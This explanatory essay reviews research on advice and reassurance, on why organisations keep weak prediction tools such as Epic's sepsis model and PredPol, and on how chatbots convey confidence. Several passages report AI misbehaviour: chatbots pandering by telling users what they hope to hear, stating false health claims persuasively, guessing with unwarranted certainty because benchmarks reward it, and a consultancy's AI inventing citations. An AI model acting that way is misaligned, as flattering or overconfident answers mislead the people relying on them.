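In *Expert Financial Advice Neurobiologically “Offloads” Financial Decision-Making under Risk*, Engelmann, Capra and colleagues (2009) studied what happens in the brain when people receive advice. They scanned 24 participants who chose repeatedly between a sure payment and a lottery for 1,000 units, worth $16. The chance of winning ranged from 1% to 99%. On half of the trials, participants saw the recommendation of an economist whose credentials the researchers had described at length.

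The economist's rule, to take any sure payment of at least 200 units, was too cautious. It would mean taking a sure 600 over a 99% chance of 1,000, which is worth 990 on average. Participants' choices matched the economist's recommendation 64% of the time when they could not see it and 73% of the time when they could.

Activity in several brain regions rose and fell with the value of the options when people had no advice, but the researchers found no such positive relationship when people had advice. They concluded that people had "offloaded" valuing the options to the expert. The comparison of particular regions is somewhat biased, because the researchers chose most of those regions because their activity had tracked value without advice. *Regional Brain Changes Occurring during Disobedience to “Experts” in Financial Decision-Making* reports a similar difference and suggests that people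 may have an "obedience reflex" toward experts, whether the advice is good or bad.

Offloading a calculation saves effort but doesn't necessarily relieve anxiety. The best hint of relief comes from the anterior insula, a region that researchers associate with risk and negative emotion. It was more active when participants ignored the expert than when they followed the advice, but it was also more active overall on trials with advice than on trials without it. Insula activity is a poor measure of distress, since the region responds to many other things. Even if it did measure distress, these results would mean that the advice made people feel worse on average, and that following it spared them a discomfort the advice itself had created.

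### Loss of control and false patterns

Another line of research proposes that people dislike lacking control and restore a sense of order by seeing patterns that do not exist. If so, anxious clients might also see skill in a forecaster's random record. *Lacking Control Increases Illusory Pattern Perception* (Whitson and Galinsky, 2008) reported six experiments with about 25 to 50 participants each. In one, people recalled a threatening situation in which they either had control or lacked it, then looked at ten pictures of random dots. Those who had recalled lacking control saw an average of 2.9 images in the dots, compared with 0.9 for the others.

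A stock-market version was closer to forecasting. Participants read that the market was either volatile or stable, then saw 24 statements about company A and 12 about company B, with one third of each set negative. Of those told the market was volatile, 25% invested in company B, compared with 58% of those told it was stable. The volatile-market group also remembered five negative statements about company B, although they had seen only four. But investors in a volatile market have a good reason to prefer the company they know more about, so the choice itself may not reflect a false pattern.

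The statistical evidence was weak. In nearly every test, chance alone would produce such a difference between 2% and 9% of the time. Experiments on a large, real effect would normally include some results much harder to attribute to chance. Whitson and Galinsky argued that their consistent findings made up for the small samples, but results will also look consistent if researchers tend to publish only the experiments that worked.

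*Experimental manipulations of personal control do not increase illusory pattern perception* (2018) supports that suspicion. Its experiments found no effect, and a Bayesian analysis favored the hypothesis of no effect. A repeat of an earlier meta-analysis, which pools the results of many studies, found strong evidence of publication bias. Asking people to recall a time without control may also change more than their sense of control. *What do we manipulate when reminding people of (not) having control?* reports that the memories people recall in the two conditions differ in how emotional they are, among other things. *Lacking Control* reports that people saw more false patterns after lacking control in bad situations but fewer after lacking it in good ones, so some of the original effect may have come from thinking about something bad.

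Greenaway, Louis and Hornsey (2013), in *Loss of Control Increases Belief in Precognition*, came closer to testing whether predictions comfort people. They gave 53 students a scientific abstract claiming either that people can sense the future or that they cannot. Students who read that it was possible rated their control over their own lives at 5.37 out of 7, compared with 4.75 for the others. The study had no neutral group, so the first abstract could have reassured students or the second could have discouraged them.

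A further experiment with 132 students added a neutral abstract and asked people to recall having or lacking control. Greenaway and colleagues found that belief in precognition increased felt control among those who had recalled lacking it. But the recall task made no difference to felt control on average across the three abstracts, which raises doubts about whether the task worked as intended. The researchers also measured control rather than anxiety, and reading that prediction is possible is different from receiving a prediction.

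### Money doctors

Economists have worked out the consequences of anxiety relief more fully than psychologists have tested it. In *Money Doctors*, Gennaioli, Shleifer and Vishny (2015) modeled investors who hire managers they trust because that trust makes a given investment feel less risky. In the model, managers can charge for this, so clients earn less than the market on average after fees, but still prefer hiring a manager to investing on their own. The finance researcher Benjamin Loos explains in UNSW BusinessThink's *Trust vs fees* that one of the model's critical assumptions is that investors are too anxious to invest alone.

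An example with invented numbers shows how this can leave a client better off. Suppose a client has $100,000, and their worry counts as a cost equal to what they would pay to be rid of it for a year.

| Choice | Expected gain | Fee | Cost of worry | Net value to client |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Savings account | $1,000 | $0 | $0 | $1,000 |
| Share fund, alone | $6,000 | $0 | $7,000 | −$1,000 |
| Same shares, trusted manager | $6,000 | $1,500 | $2,000 | $2,500 |

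The manager's shares do no better than the fund, and after the fee the client earns $1,500 less than someone who bought the fund alone. But without the manager, this client would have left the money in a savings account, so hiring the manager raises the client's expected gain after fees from $1,000 to $4,500.

The example also shows why competition does not drive fees down to costs. Suppose a rival manager inspires less trust, so that worry costs the client $3,000 instead of $2,000. The rival would have to charge $500 to be equally attractive, so the trusted manager can charge $1,000 more for the same shares.

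Weber, Germann and Loos tested the model in a laboratory in *Trust and Delegated Investing*. Participants first played a game that showed how much money other players returned when entrusted with it. They then invested through managers who had returned different amounts. People took substantially more risk with the more trustworthy manager, even when that manager charged more. This supports the link between trust and risk-taking, though people might take more risk because they expect someone who treated others fairly to treat them fairly too, not because they feel calmer.

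In the model, trust makes shares feel less risky without changing how risky they are. This reassurance corrects the fear of a client who had exaggerated the risk. But a retiree who cannot afford a 30% loss may have been right to be afraid, and the same reassurance could lead them to take too much risk. Gennaioli and colleagues also show that trust leads managers to pander to clients who hold mistaken expectations. For example, a client who is sure that a fashionable industry will keep growing will find a manager willing to sell them shares in it.

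### Belief in AI predictions and horoscopes

*Super-intelligence or Superstition?* (Lee, Amores and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people believe AI predictions for the same reasons they believe horoscopes. The 238 participants filled in mock astrology and personality assessments and played an investment game. Each then read made-up predictions about their future investing, presented as coming from an AI, from astrology and from personality psychology.

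People found the predictions fairly convincing. The AI's predictions received an estimated validity rating of 5.10 out of 7, though this estimate is for women with a bachelor's degree who had received good news. Astrology scored 0.66 points lower, and personality psychology scored about the same as AI. Participants who believed one source tended to believe the others. Those who believed more in the paranormal also rated the AI higher, but only modestly so. A 20-point difference on the paranormal belief scale, which ran from 15 to 95, corresponded to a difference of about 0.4 points on the seven-point validity scale.

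These correlations may arise because some people give high ratings to whatever a researcher shows them. The experiment gives little sign that anxious people were especially ready to believe the predictions. Emotional stability, a personality trait on which anxious people tend to score low, had no significant effect on how valid the predictions seemed. Passing anxiety about a particular decision could still have an effect.

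Lee and colleagues randomly assigned people to receive positive or negative predictions. Those who received negative predictions rated them 1.19 points less valid, whatever the source, so good news caused people to believe the predictions more. Wishful thinking could explain this, but so could participants' sincere belief that they were good investors. Either way, an AI that tells people what they hope to hear will seem more accurate than one that doesn't, until the outcome is known. Training a chatbot on users' ratings could lead to the same pandering that Gennaioli and colleagues predict for money managers.

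### Asking a chatbot for reassurance

Some people now ask chatbots to tell their fortunes, for instance from a birth chart or tarot cards. Many more ask whether a headache is serious, whether a debt is manageable or whether a partner is about to leave. A chatbot suits the cycle of worry and relief because it is available at night and will answer the same question as often as someone asks, whereas a human fortune-teller charges for each visit and a friend eventually loses patience.

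Therapists who treat obsessive-compulsive disorder and health anxiety recognize a cycle in which a patient asks a doctor or relative whether a symptom is dangerous, feels better for a while, begins to doubt the answer and asks again. Many therapists discourage repeated reassurance because they think it keeps the worry going. The answers are usually correct, since most headaches, for example, are harmless. Repeated asking is therefore not by itself a sign that the advice is bad, and an accurate chatbot could reinforce the habit just as an inaccurate one could.

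Surveys cannot settle whether relief brings people back. If anxious people use chatbots more, anxiety may lead them to ask, or repeated asking may make them more anxious. An illness could also cause both, by giving people more to worry about and more questions. Interviews in which users say a chatbot calmed them are better evidence of relief, but those users might have calmed down just as quickly without it.

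An experiment could separate these explanations. Researchers could recruit people who are waiting for a real result, such as an exam grade, and give some of them an AI prediction and others a neutral message from the same chatbot. They would measure anxiety before and after, then offer everyone another prediction for a small fee. They could also tell some participants in advance that the predictions are no better than chance, to test whether a prediction still relieves anxiety when people don't believe it.

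None of the experiments described above followed people through that whole cycle with an AI advisor. The closest AI result is probably from Marcoccia and colleagues' film questions, where access to a chatbot made people more confident but less accurate. Few people would be anxious about the color of a film costume, however, and feeling sure of an answer is not the same as feeling relieved by it. There is little direct evidence that relief keeps people relying on inaccurate AI, and the idea remains a plausible inference from research on human advisors.

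### When comfort does harm

Comfort is a real benefit. If nothing a person does can affect the outcome, someone who pays for a prediction and has a pleasant week because of it seems to have received what they paid for. A student who has already taken an exam, for example, loses little by believing a cheerful prediction, apart from some extra disappointment if the grade is bad.

The objection is much weaker when the person acts on the prediction or delays getting help because of it. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a chatbot tells someone a lump they found is nothing. The relief is worth $200 to them, and skipping the doctor saves them $150. If the lump is serious, the delay will do harm they would have paid $50,000 to avoid. With a 2% chance that it is serious, the expected harm is $1,000, more than the $350 they gain. With a 0.5% chance, the expected harm is only $250, so skipping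 the visit is reasonable.

The break-even point is a risk of 0.7%. To know whether their risk is above or below that, the person needs an accurate estimate, and a chatbot that gives the same reassurance about every lump cannot provide one. Some people with dangerous lumps would have seen a doctor if they had stayed worried.

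## Why organizations keep prediction tools that perform poorly

The people who run a hospital or an army have to plan together and persuade outsiders that they are doing their jobs properly. A forecast can help them do both, even if it is no more accurate than a guess.

### Forecasts "for planning purposes"

The economist Kenneth Arrow was a US Army weather officer in the Second World War, according to Marginal Revolution's *Kenneth Arrow, weather officer* (2018). Some of his colleagues had to forecast the weather a month ahead. Statisticians in the group checked the forecasts and found them no better than chance. The forecasters accepted this and asked to stop. They were told that the commanding general knew the forecasts were no good, but "he needs them for planning purposes."

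The story is better sourced than most anecdotes of this kind. *Why economic forecasting is such a worthless waste of time* (Syll, 2014) reprints Arrow's own words from a 1992 essay, "I Know a Hawk from a Handsaw." But Arrow was recalling other people's forecasts almost fifty years later, and he gave the general's reply only approximately.

The general's answer makes some sense, because a shared forecast can keep different units' plans consistent. Suppose an air base and a supply depot each prepare for either a wet month or a dry one, and any mismatch between their plans wastes $30,000, whatever the weather. If they guess separately, they will disagree half the time and waste an average of $15,000 a month. If they both follow the same forecast, they will never disagree, so the forecast saves them $15,000 a month even if it isn't accurate at all.

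A coin toss would coordinate the base and the depot just as well, and preparing for the season's usual weather would probably work better. But neither would want to defend a plan based on a coin toss. A forecast from the weather office lets them settle the argument without either side having to give way, and it looks like a proper reason for the plan.

### Information as a sign of competence

In *Information in organizations as signal and symbol*, Feldman and March (1981) observe that organizations often gather information at great expense and then ignore it. Managers who wanted information only to make better choices would stop collecting it once it cost more than it was worth. According to a summary of the argument on the blog Eight to Late (2012), the amount of information serves as a measure of the decision-maker's competence.

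Commissioning a forecast makes a manager look careful, even if the manager never uses it. This works best where outsiders cannot easily tell a good decision from a bad one. A board may have to wait ten years to learn whether a new factory was a mistake, but it can see straight away whether the manager commissioned a forecast of demand.

Meyer and Rowan (1977) argued in *Institutionalized Organizations* that organizations adopt the practices society regards as rational, and gain legitimacy and resources by doing so whether or not the practices work. They counted technical procedures for accounting, choosing staff and processing data among these practices, and wrote of such procedures, "Their use displays responsibility and avoids claims of negligence." Because these practices can interfere with the actual work, organizations let the work diverge from them. Staff use their own judgment, and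 managers assume in good faith that all is well instead of inspecting.

If this is right, organizations that buy a prediction tool for appearances should be slower to measure its accuracy, and less concerned when staff ignore it, than organizations that want accurate predictions.

In *Trust in Numbers* (1995), the historian Theodore Porter argued that officials turn to calculation and fixed rules when outsiders distrust their judgment. The US Army Corps of Engineers had to defend its dams and canals against rival agencies and other opponents, and it developed elaborate methods of comparing costs with benefits. French state engineers, whose position was more secure, had more freedom to rely on their own expertise.

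Accurate numbers can serve this purpose too. Outsiders can also check a recorded prediction, which they can't do with a private hunch. Researchers and reporters exposed the weaknesses of two widely sold tools this way, one for hospitals and one for police.

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and patients are more likely to survive if doctors treat it early. In 2018 Epic Systems, a company that sells electronic health records, released a model that used those records to predict which patients would develop sepsis. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted the model.

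Researchers usually grade such models by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to one who does not. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model 1.

| Version and test | AUC |
|---|---|
| First version, Epic's figures | 0.76–0.83 |
| First version, University of Michigan, 2018–2019 | 0.63 |
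| First version, range of external tests | 0.47–0.83 |
| First version, four health systems, 2023–2025 | 0.65–0.84 |
| Second version, same four health systems | 0.82–0.92 |

The first two rows come from the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, the third from *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, and the last two from *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026).

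The Michigan study, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), covered 38,455 hospital stays. In every 1,000 stays, about 70 patients had sepsis. The model flagged nearly 200 patients, including about 23 of those with sepsis, and missed the other 47. It performed poorly but still had some value, because doctors would have had to examine about eight flagged patients to find one case, compared with about 14 patients picked at random.

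Much of the gap between Epic's figures and Michigan's came from how each defined sepsis. Epic identified cases from billing codes and dated their onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model can do well on that test by picking up signs that doctors already suspect sepsis. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors' suspicions* (2024) reports a later study of 77,000 patients, in which the model looked accurate when researchers included predictions it made after tests or treatment had begun, too late for a warning to be of much use.

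Epic objected that the Michigan researchers had not calibrated the model for their own patients and had defined sepsis differently from Epic, according to Pew's *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight*. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, accepted that Epic's analysis was not wrong on its own terms but argued that Epic's definition of sepsis was not the one that matters to patients.

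The health systems chose the sepsis model, while their doctors and nurses dealt with its alerts. Staff could easily see the false alarms, but missed cases were much harder to count because they produced no alert. STAT's *In the battle of sepsis algorithms, performance alone doesn’t predict victory* reports that the model sent so many alerts that doctors ignored them or hospitals turned them off.

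Many hospitals kept using Epic's sepsis prediction model despite its poor performance. Epic released a second version in November 2022. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites figures from Epic showing that 125 organizations were still using the first version in May 2025, while 78 were using the second. By August, 95 organizations with 731 hospitals were using the second version, but more than 100 organizations still had the first.

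Ignorance of a tool's poor performance does not fully explain why organizations keep it. The four health systems that Wong and colleagues studied all used the first version to trigger alerts until they installed the second. The University of Michigan, one of the four, seems to have switched around November 2024, more than three years after its own researchers published the AUC of 0.63.

Michigan may have thought a weak alert was better than none. Hospitals also face outside pressure to have one. International guidelines strongly recommend screening patients for sepsis, and US federal agencies judge hospitals on their sepsis rates. An alert system lets a hospital show that it is screening, as Meyer and Rowan would expect.

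Another, simpler motive is money. Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic pays hospitals that use its EHR algorithms, report finds* says that Epic paid health systems up to $1 million for adopting its predictive algorithms. Epic responded that its sepsis model saved lives, citing a 22% drop in sepsis deaths at one health system, Prisma Health, and a 7% drop at Yale. The model might have caused these drops, but so might staff paying more attention to sepsis or diagnosing milder cases.

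### Predictive policing in Plainfield

Geolitica, called PredPol until 2021, sold police departments software that predicted where and when crimes would occur. In 2018, the software made around 80 predictions a day for Plainfield, New Jersey, a city of about 54,000 people. Each prediction covered one type of crime in a square about 500 feet wide during a shift of more than 11 hours. The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023) compared 23,631 of these predictions with police reports and found that fewer than 100 matched a crime, a success rate below 0.5%.

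That figure makes the software look worse than it was. The Markup's *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023) reports that the city recorded only 336 crimes of the relevant types in the period. Even if each crime had matched a different prediction, the success rate would have been only 1.4%. A fairer measure is the share of crimes the software anticipated, which was 34 out of 336, or 10%. The Markup called the software's performance slightly better than throwing darts at a map.

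A police chief would want to compare the software with officers' own knowledge, but The Markup did not measure that. Many officers in Elgin, Illinois, where the police also bought the software, believed their own predictions were much the same as the software's, according to a thesis by their chief, Ana Lalley.

Plainfield's officers can't have been badly misled, because they hardly used the predictions. According to records, police were in the predicted place at the predicted time for 129 of 23,760 predictions, and officials said even these visits were coincidences. The police department had chosen the software, and the contract listed a fee of $20,500 for the first year and $15,500 for a second. Captain David Guarino said the department had wanted to be more effective, and that it got rid of the software because officers rarely, if ever, used it. He also mentioned concerns about accuracy.

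Geolitica's website, however, quoted a former Plainfield sergeant, Larry Brown, who described training more than 100 officers to patrol the predicted areas and praised the results. Guarino did not know how Brown had reached that conclusion, and the patrol records support Guarino. Another department could not have learned this from the website.

Reporters measured the errors about five years too late for the department to act on the results, and most police departments would have struggled to measure them. Geolitica argued that patrols deter crime, so when no crime followed a prediction, the prediction might have been wrong or the patrol might have prevented the crime. Testing this argument requires knowing which predictions the police responded to, and of the 38 departments The Markup asked, only Plainfield supplied enough of that information. Geolitica planned to close at the end of 2023.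 A larger company, SoundThinking, hired its engineers and took on its customers, but said it had not bought the prediction code.

### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

Australia's employment department bought a report rather than a prediction tool, and the report contained factual errors. The department hired the consulting firm Deloitte in December 2024 for about A$440,000, according to CFO Dive. It wanted independent advice on whether a computer system was working as intended. City AM's *Deloitte refunds Australian government after AI ‘made up citations’ in report* says the system automatically penalizes jobseekers. Independent advice is useful partly because outsiders accept it.

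The final report, dated July 4, 2025, cited several works that do not exist, including two books attributed to the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford. A welfare academic noticed, and a journalist took a list of them to the department on August 22, according to letters released by the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025). Nobody in the department seems to have spotted them in the seven weeks between.

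The department had agreed that Deloitte could use an AI tool to analyze computer code. Deloitte's staff had also used generative AI to complete citations and shorten the summary of a court case. In a letter released by the Department of Finance (2025), Deloitte first said that staff had reviewed the AI's output and caught some but not all of the errors. Six weeks later, Deloitte (2025) apologized and accepted that staff had not followed appropriate review processes.

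The department demanded back the final payment of A$97,587.11, about 22% of the contract, and Deloitte refunded it. But the department kept the report and asked for a corrected version, which Deloitte supplied with the same findings and recommendations. The new version also recorded the agreed use of AI on the code, a use the department never objected to.

If Deloitte could replace the false citations without changing any conclusion, the conclusions probably did not depend on them. That may be innocent, because much of the work was comparing computer code with the law and official policy, and the academic sources may have been background. But Feldman and March would also expect this of references included to make a report look thorough. According to the journalist's enquiry, Deloitte had cited one real article under the wrong title to support a point about software design, although the article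 argued against excessive conditions on welfare.

### A required tool that judges ignored

Plainfield's police paid for predictions and did not use them, which means that sales figures are a poor guide to reliance. Pennsylvania's courts provide a more thoroughly studied example. Pruss (2023), in *Ghosting the Machine*, interviewed 23 judges and other officials about a tool that estimates the risk that a defendant will reoffend. (The breakdown in the methods section adds up to 22, of whom 15 were judges.)

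State legislators ordered the tool in 2010, and courts began using it in July 2020. It adds up points for factors such as age and previous convictions. If the total is low or high, the form the judge receives includes the words "Additional Information", which suggest ordering a report on the defendant before sentencing. The designers hoped these reports would help judges find people who could safely receive a sentence other than prison.

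Only two of the judges said they regularly consulted the tool, and neither could remember it affecting a decision to order a report. Use among other judges may be even lower, since only 17% of the judges Pruss approached agreed to talk, and those who did were probably more interested in such tools than most. The state sentencing commission's own analysis also found no change in how often judges ordered reports.

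Most of the judges did not show algorithm aversion, where people lose faith in a tool after seeing it make mistakes. Several did not know where the tool appeared on the form. One phoned a supervisor during the interview because they didn't believe the county had such a tool. Others already knew how often they wanted reports and saw no reason to change. Four judges supported risk assessment in general, but only one of them regularly looked at this version. After years of public opposition, the commission had removed the most controversial features, including the display of the risk score, which left judges with little they could use.

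Kentucky's bail judges had to give a reason for departing from a recommendation, but Pennsylvania's judges could ignore a few words on a form without explaining why.

The tool did satisfy a legal requirement. Commission staff told Pruss that the law required them to introduce it despite the criticism. In a later summary, Pruss argues that it also created a false impression that the state had done something about mass incarceration. This resembles the separation of official structure from daily work that Meyer and Rowan described. The judges, one of whom said they were "elected to be a judge, not a robot," had authority of their own and felt little need to add to it with a number, which also fits Porter's argument.

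### Ordinary reasons to keep a weak tool

Legitimacy is a tempting explanation because it can fit almost any case, and managers rarely admit to it. Cheaper explanations deserve a hearing first.

Price is one reason organizations keep prediction tools that perform poorly. Plainfield could try Geolitica's software for $20,500 without expecting much from it. A hospital that already uses Epic's records software can switch on Epic's model more easily than a rival's, and Epic may pay the hospital more than the model costs. Contracts also keep tools in place for a while after people stop wanting them.

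Past investment may matter too. Pennsylvania had worked on its tool for nearly a decade, and officials may have been reluctant to waste that effort, although the law gave them no choice. Unlike past investment, the work of switching can be a good reason to keep an old tool. Before Mass General Brigham, a large Massachusetts health system, could test Epic's second version, its staff had to match the model's inputs to local records and train it on about 250,000 patient visits. A hospital that stays with the first version may be avoiding that work.

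Many organizations also don't know how well their tools perform. Wong and colleagues note that health systems commonly install sepsis models without testing them on their own patients. With the second version of Epic's model, one of the four health systems had to set the alert at a score of 14 to catch 60% of sepsis cases, while another had to set it at 37. A hospital that borrowed the wrong threshold could miss many cases or get too many alerts to handle.

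Finally, a tool can be poor and still worth having. It pays to check every patient it flags if

*share of alerts that are correct × benefit of catching one case > cost of one check*

When 12% of alerts are correct, as at Michigan, the alerts are worthwhile only if catching one case is worth more than about eight checks. That seems likely, since untreated sepsis can kill, but a correct alert helps only if the doctor did not already suspect sepsis. If only a quarter of the correct alerts met that condition, 3% of all alerts would be useful, and one catch would have to be worth more than about 33 checks. Staff who get frequent false alarms also learn to ignore the true ones.

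The second version does better on this point, with an AUC that was still between 0.80 and 0.90 when Wong and colleagues counted only predictions made before doctors first showed signs of suspecting sepsis. They also write that it outperforms several simpler scores that hospitals use, though not some newer sepsis models. It still raises many false alarms, with 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that develops within 12 hours. Even so, a hospital could reasonably keep it for reasons other than legitimacy.

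If managers keep a tool only because it is cheap, a higher price should end its use. If they keep it for legitimacy, its use should continue despite both a higher price and a bad test. The same should be true of forecasts that clients buy to avoid blame. Arrow's general fits this pattern, because he knew that the forecasts were worthless. Michigan also kept its tool after a bad test, but that test showed the model was better than nothing, so the hospital's choice fits more than one explanation.

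### Flawed AI and struggling institutions

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI Snake Oil* (2024) that flawed AI appeals to institutions that are already struggling. An employer swamped with job applications, for example, will be tempted by any quick filter, even one that barely works. On this view, exposing one bad product does not help much, because the pressure that made it attractive remains and another vendor will offer something similar.

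Pennsylvania fits the argument fairly well, at least as an explanation of why legislators wanted a tool. But well-regarded institutions buy weak tools too. The University of Michigan's hospital used Epic's first model, and it had researchers who could measure how poorly the model performed. Porter's account may explain such cases better, because it applies to institutions that outsiders judge, whether or not they are failing. Even a good hospital has to show that it treats sepsis well when federal agencies grade it on sepsis. The argument also risks being circular if the main evidence that an institution is struggling is that it bought a flawed tool.

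An overwhelmed institution might do even worse without the tool. Suppose an employer receives 1,000 applications, 50 of them from strong candidates, and has time to read 100. Reading 100 at random would turn up about 5 strong candidates, while using a filter only twice as good as chance would turn up 10. The employer gains, but applicants may not, because ten companies using the same filter may reject the same person ten times, while random selection would give that person a new chance at each company.

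Struggling institutions may also be less able to find out that an AI tool is flawed, rather than more attracted to flawed tools. Mass General Brigham ran Epic's second model for more than five months in 2024, across 198,494 patient visits, and hid the scores from clinicians while Dutta and colleagues evaluated them. It would consider using the model on patients only after this test. A small hospital with no data scientists can't easily run such a test and may have to rely on the vendor's claims.

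## Showing users how confident the AI is

A hospital that cannot test a prediction tool could still use it more safely if the tool marked the predictions most likely to be wrong. A confidence display uses a number, a phrase or a highlight to show how likely an answer is to be right. An AI can also decline to answer when its confidence is low. People often treat confidence as a sign of accuracy, a habit that works against confidence displays and that advisors can exploit.

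### Why sounding sure pays

Wake Forest University (2001) described experiments in which two advisors predicted whether stocks would rise. Both were right equally often, but most participants thought the more confident one was more knowledgeable. Price and Stone (2004) called this the confidence heuristic, in which people assume that a more confident advisor knows more and is right more often. The heuristic works well enough when more confident advisors are more accurate, but it fails when advisors can raise their stated confidence without improving their forecasts.

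Advisors who sell their advice have a reason to overstate their confidence. In the experiments in Radzevick and Moore's *Competing to Be Certain (But Wrong)* (2011), overconfidence helped advisors sell their advice, and competition for buyers made them more overconfident. Crossing Wall Street's *Humans prefer cockiness to expertise* describes an experiment of this kind, in which buyers could see how confident each advisor was before paying for a guess about someone's weight. The more confident advisors found more buyers from the start, and advisors gave increasingly precise answers as the game went on. In later rounds, buyers tended to avoid advisors who had been wrong, but their preference for confidence outweighed this.

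Overconfidence can backfire once people see the errors. Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, asked 184 people to estimate strangers' weights from photographs, with help from a fictional advisor. The advisor was either confident (95% on average) or hesitant (30%), and was either right or wrong on five photographs in a row. Participants learned the true weight after each one. They later rated the advisor's credibility from 1 to 5:

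| Advisor | Right five times | Wrong five times |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | 4.00 | 2.23 |
| Hesitant | 3.67 | 2.84 |

Being right raised the confident advisor's ratings slightly more than the hesitant advisor's, but being wrong lowered them much more. How far people moved their estimates toward the advice depended on whether the advisor had been right, and the advisor's confidence made no significant difference. An overconfident advisor therefore got the worst ratings but had about as much influence as a hesitant advisor who had been just as wrong.

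In a second study, with 377 people, participants who got no feedback gave confident advisors an average weight of 0.93 and hesitant ones 0.60, regardless of whether the advice was right. Other participants could spend a lottery ticket to find out how accurate the advisor was on the next photograph. Of those with a hesitant advisor, 53% bought this information at least once, compared with 35% of those with a confident one. So confidence also discouraged people from checking the advisor's accuracy. Declining to buy the information may have been reasonable, since a ticket was half of the most anyone could win on a photograph, and the researchers had told participants that the advisors had seen full-body pictures.

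A chatbot can be persuasive without stating any confidence. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes an experiment by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar in which 477 people asked a question of what they thought was a new AI health assistant and got false information. People found the assistant more credible when its style was more conversational, even when it claimed, for example, that ginger treats cancer better than chemotherapy.

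Liao and Sundar also gave some participants a button to verify the answer. Trust fell only among people who clicked it, and a small icon warning of possible errors was not enough to reduce trust. Where clicking was optional, the people who clicked may already have been more doubtful, so the button may look more effective than it was.

*The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) found a similar effect for warmth. The researchers gave 199 people six factual questions and a warm or neutral chatbot that was wrong half the time. Participants could search the web or consult another AI, but they agreed with wrong answers more often when the chatbot was warm. Whether they checked an answer depended mainly on existing attitudes, such as how much they already trusted chatbots. Some checked regardless of the context, while others trusted the chatbot by default. A confidence display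 may have little effect on either group, because it is meant for people who check some answers and not others.

### Why chatbots sound surer than they should

Developers compare language models on benchmarks, which are sets of questions with known answers. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that these tests teach models to guess. A typical benchmark gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know." Guessing a stranger's birthday has a 1-in-365 chance of earning the point, while answering "I don't know" has none. A model that always guesses will therefore outscore an otherwise identical one that answers "I don't know" when it is unsure. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks Kalai and colleagues examined graded answers only as right or wrong.

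They propose telling the model how confident it must be to answer and penalizing errors accordingly. If the threshold is *t*, a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points, and "I don't know" scores 0. At a threshold of 90%, an error costs 9 points. A model with a probability *p* of being right can then expect to score

*p* − 9(1 − *p*) = 10*p* − 9

by answering, which is above zero only if *p* is more than 0.9. Guessing a birthday would cost it almost 9 points on average.

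This argument explains why models guess, but it doesn't explain as well why their guesses sound so sure. On a multiple-choice test, a model could add "I'm not certain" to the right letter and still get the point. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) found another likely cause in the preference data that developers use to train models. The people who chose which answers they preferred were biased against text that expressed uncertainty. When the researchers prompted models to express their confidence, an average of 47% of the confident answers were wrong.

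The wording of chatbot answers is still a poor guide to whether they are right. According to *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), 75.3% of models' wrong answers contained no hedge. Hedges were still somewhat informative, since answers with a hedge were wrong 64.0% of the time and answers without one 40.2%. These rates imply that about 44 of every 100 answers were wrong and about 17 contained a hedge. A reader who ignored every hedged answer would avoid about 11 wrong answers and lose 6 right ones, but would still see 33 unhedged wrong answers.

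Some of the prompts left out information needed to answer them, which probably made the error rate higher than in everyday use. Only 5.7% of the attempted answers to these prompts mentioned the missing information or stated the model's assumptions.

### Scoring an advisor's confidence

The Brier score measures how far an advisor's stated probabilities are from what happened. It counts a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, then averages the squared gaps:

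*Brier score = average of (stated probability − outcome)²*

A perfect score is 0. Expected calibration error (ECE) checks only whether confidence matches accuracy on average. The researcher groups answers by stated confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and the share of right answers in each group, and averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

*ECE = sum over groups of (share of all answers) × |average confidence − share right|*

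Suppose three advisors give the same answers to ten questions, seven of them right, and differ only in the confidence they state. The last column gives the AUC, the measure used earlier for the sepsis model. Here it is the chance that a right answer has a higher stated confidence than a wrong one, with ties counted as half.

| Advisor | Stated confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
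| A | 90% on five answers (all right), 50% on five (two right) | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.86 |
| B | 70% on all ten | 0 | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| C | 95% on all ten | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.50 |

Advisor A's ECE is 0.5 × |0.9 − 1| + 0.5 × |0.5 − 0.4| = 0.10. In the Brier score, each of the five answers at 90% contributes 0.01 and each of the five at 50% contributes 0.25, so the score is 1.30/10 = 0.13.

Advisor B is perfectly calibrated, but A is more useful. Suppose a user working alone has a 60% chance of getting each question right. By accepting A's 90% answers and relying on their own judgment for the rest, the user can expect 5 + 3 = 8 right answers. B gives every answer the same 70% confidence, so the user's best option is to follow them all and get 7 right. The coin-toss forecaster described earlier, which always gives heads a 50% chance, has the same weakness. Its ECE is about 0 over many tosses, its Brier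 score is 0.25 and its AUC is 0.50.

Advisor C's inflated confidence score can be worse than no score. A user who would get 8 of the 10 questions right alone will get only 7 right if they believe the 95% and therefore follow the advisor every time.

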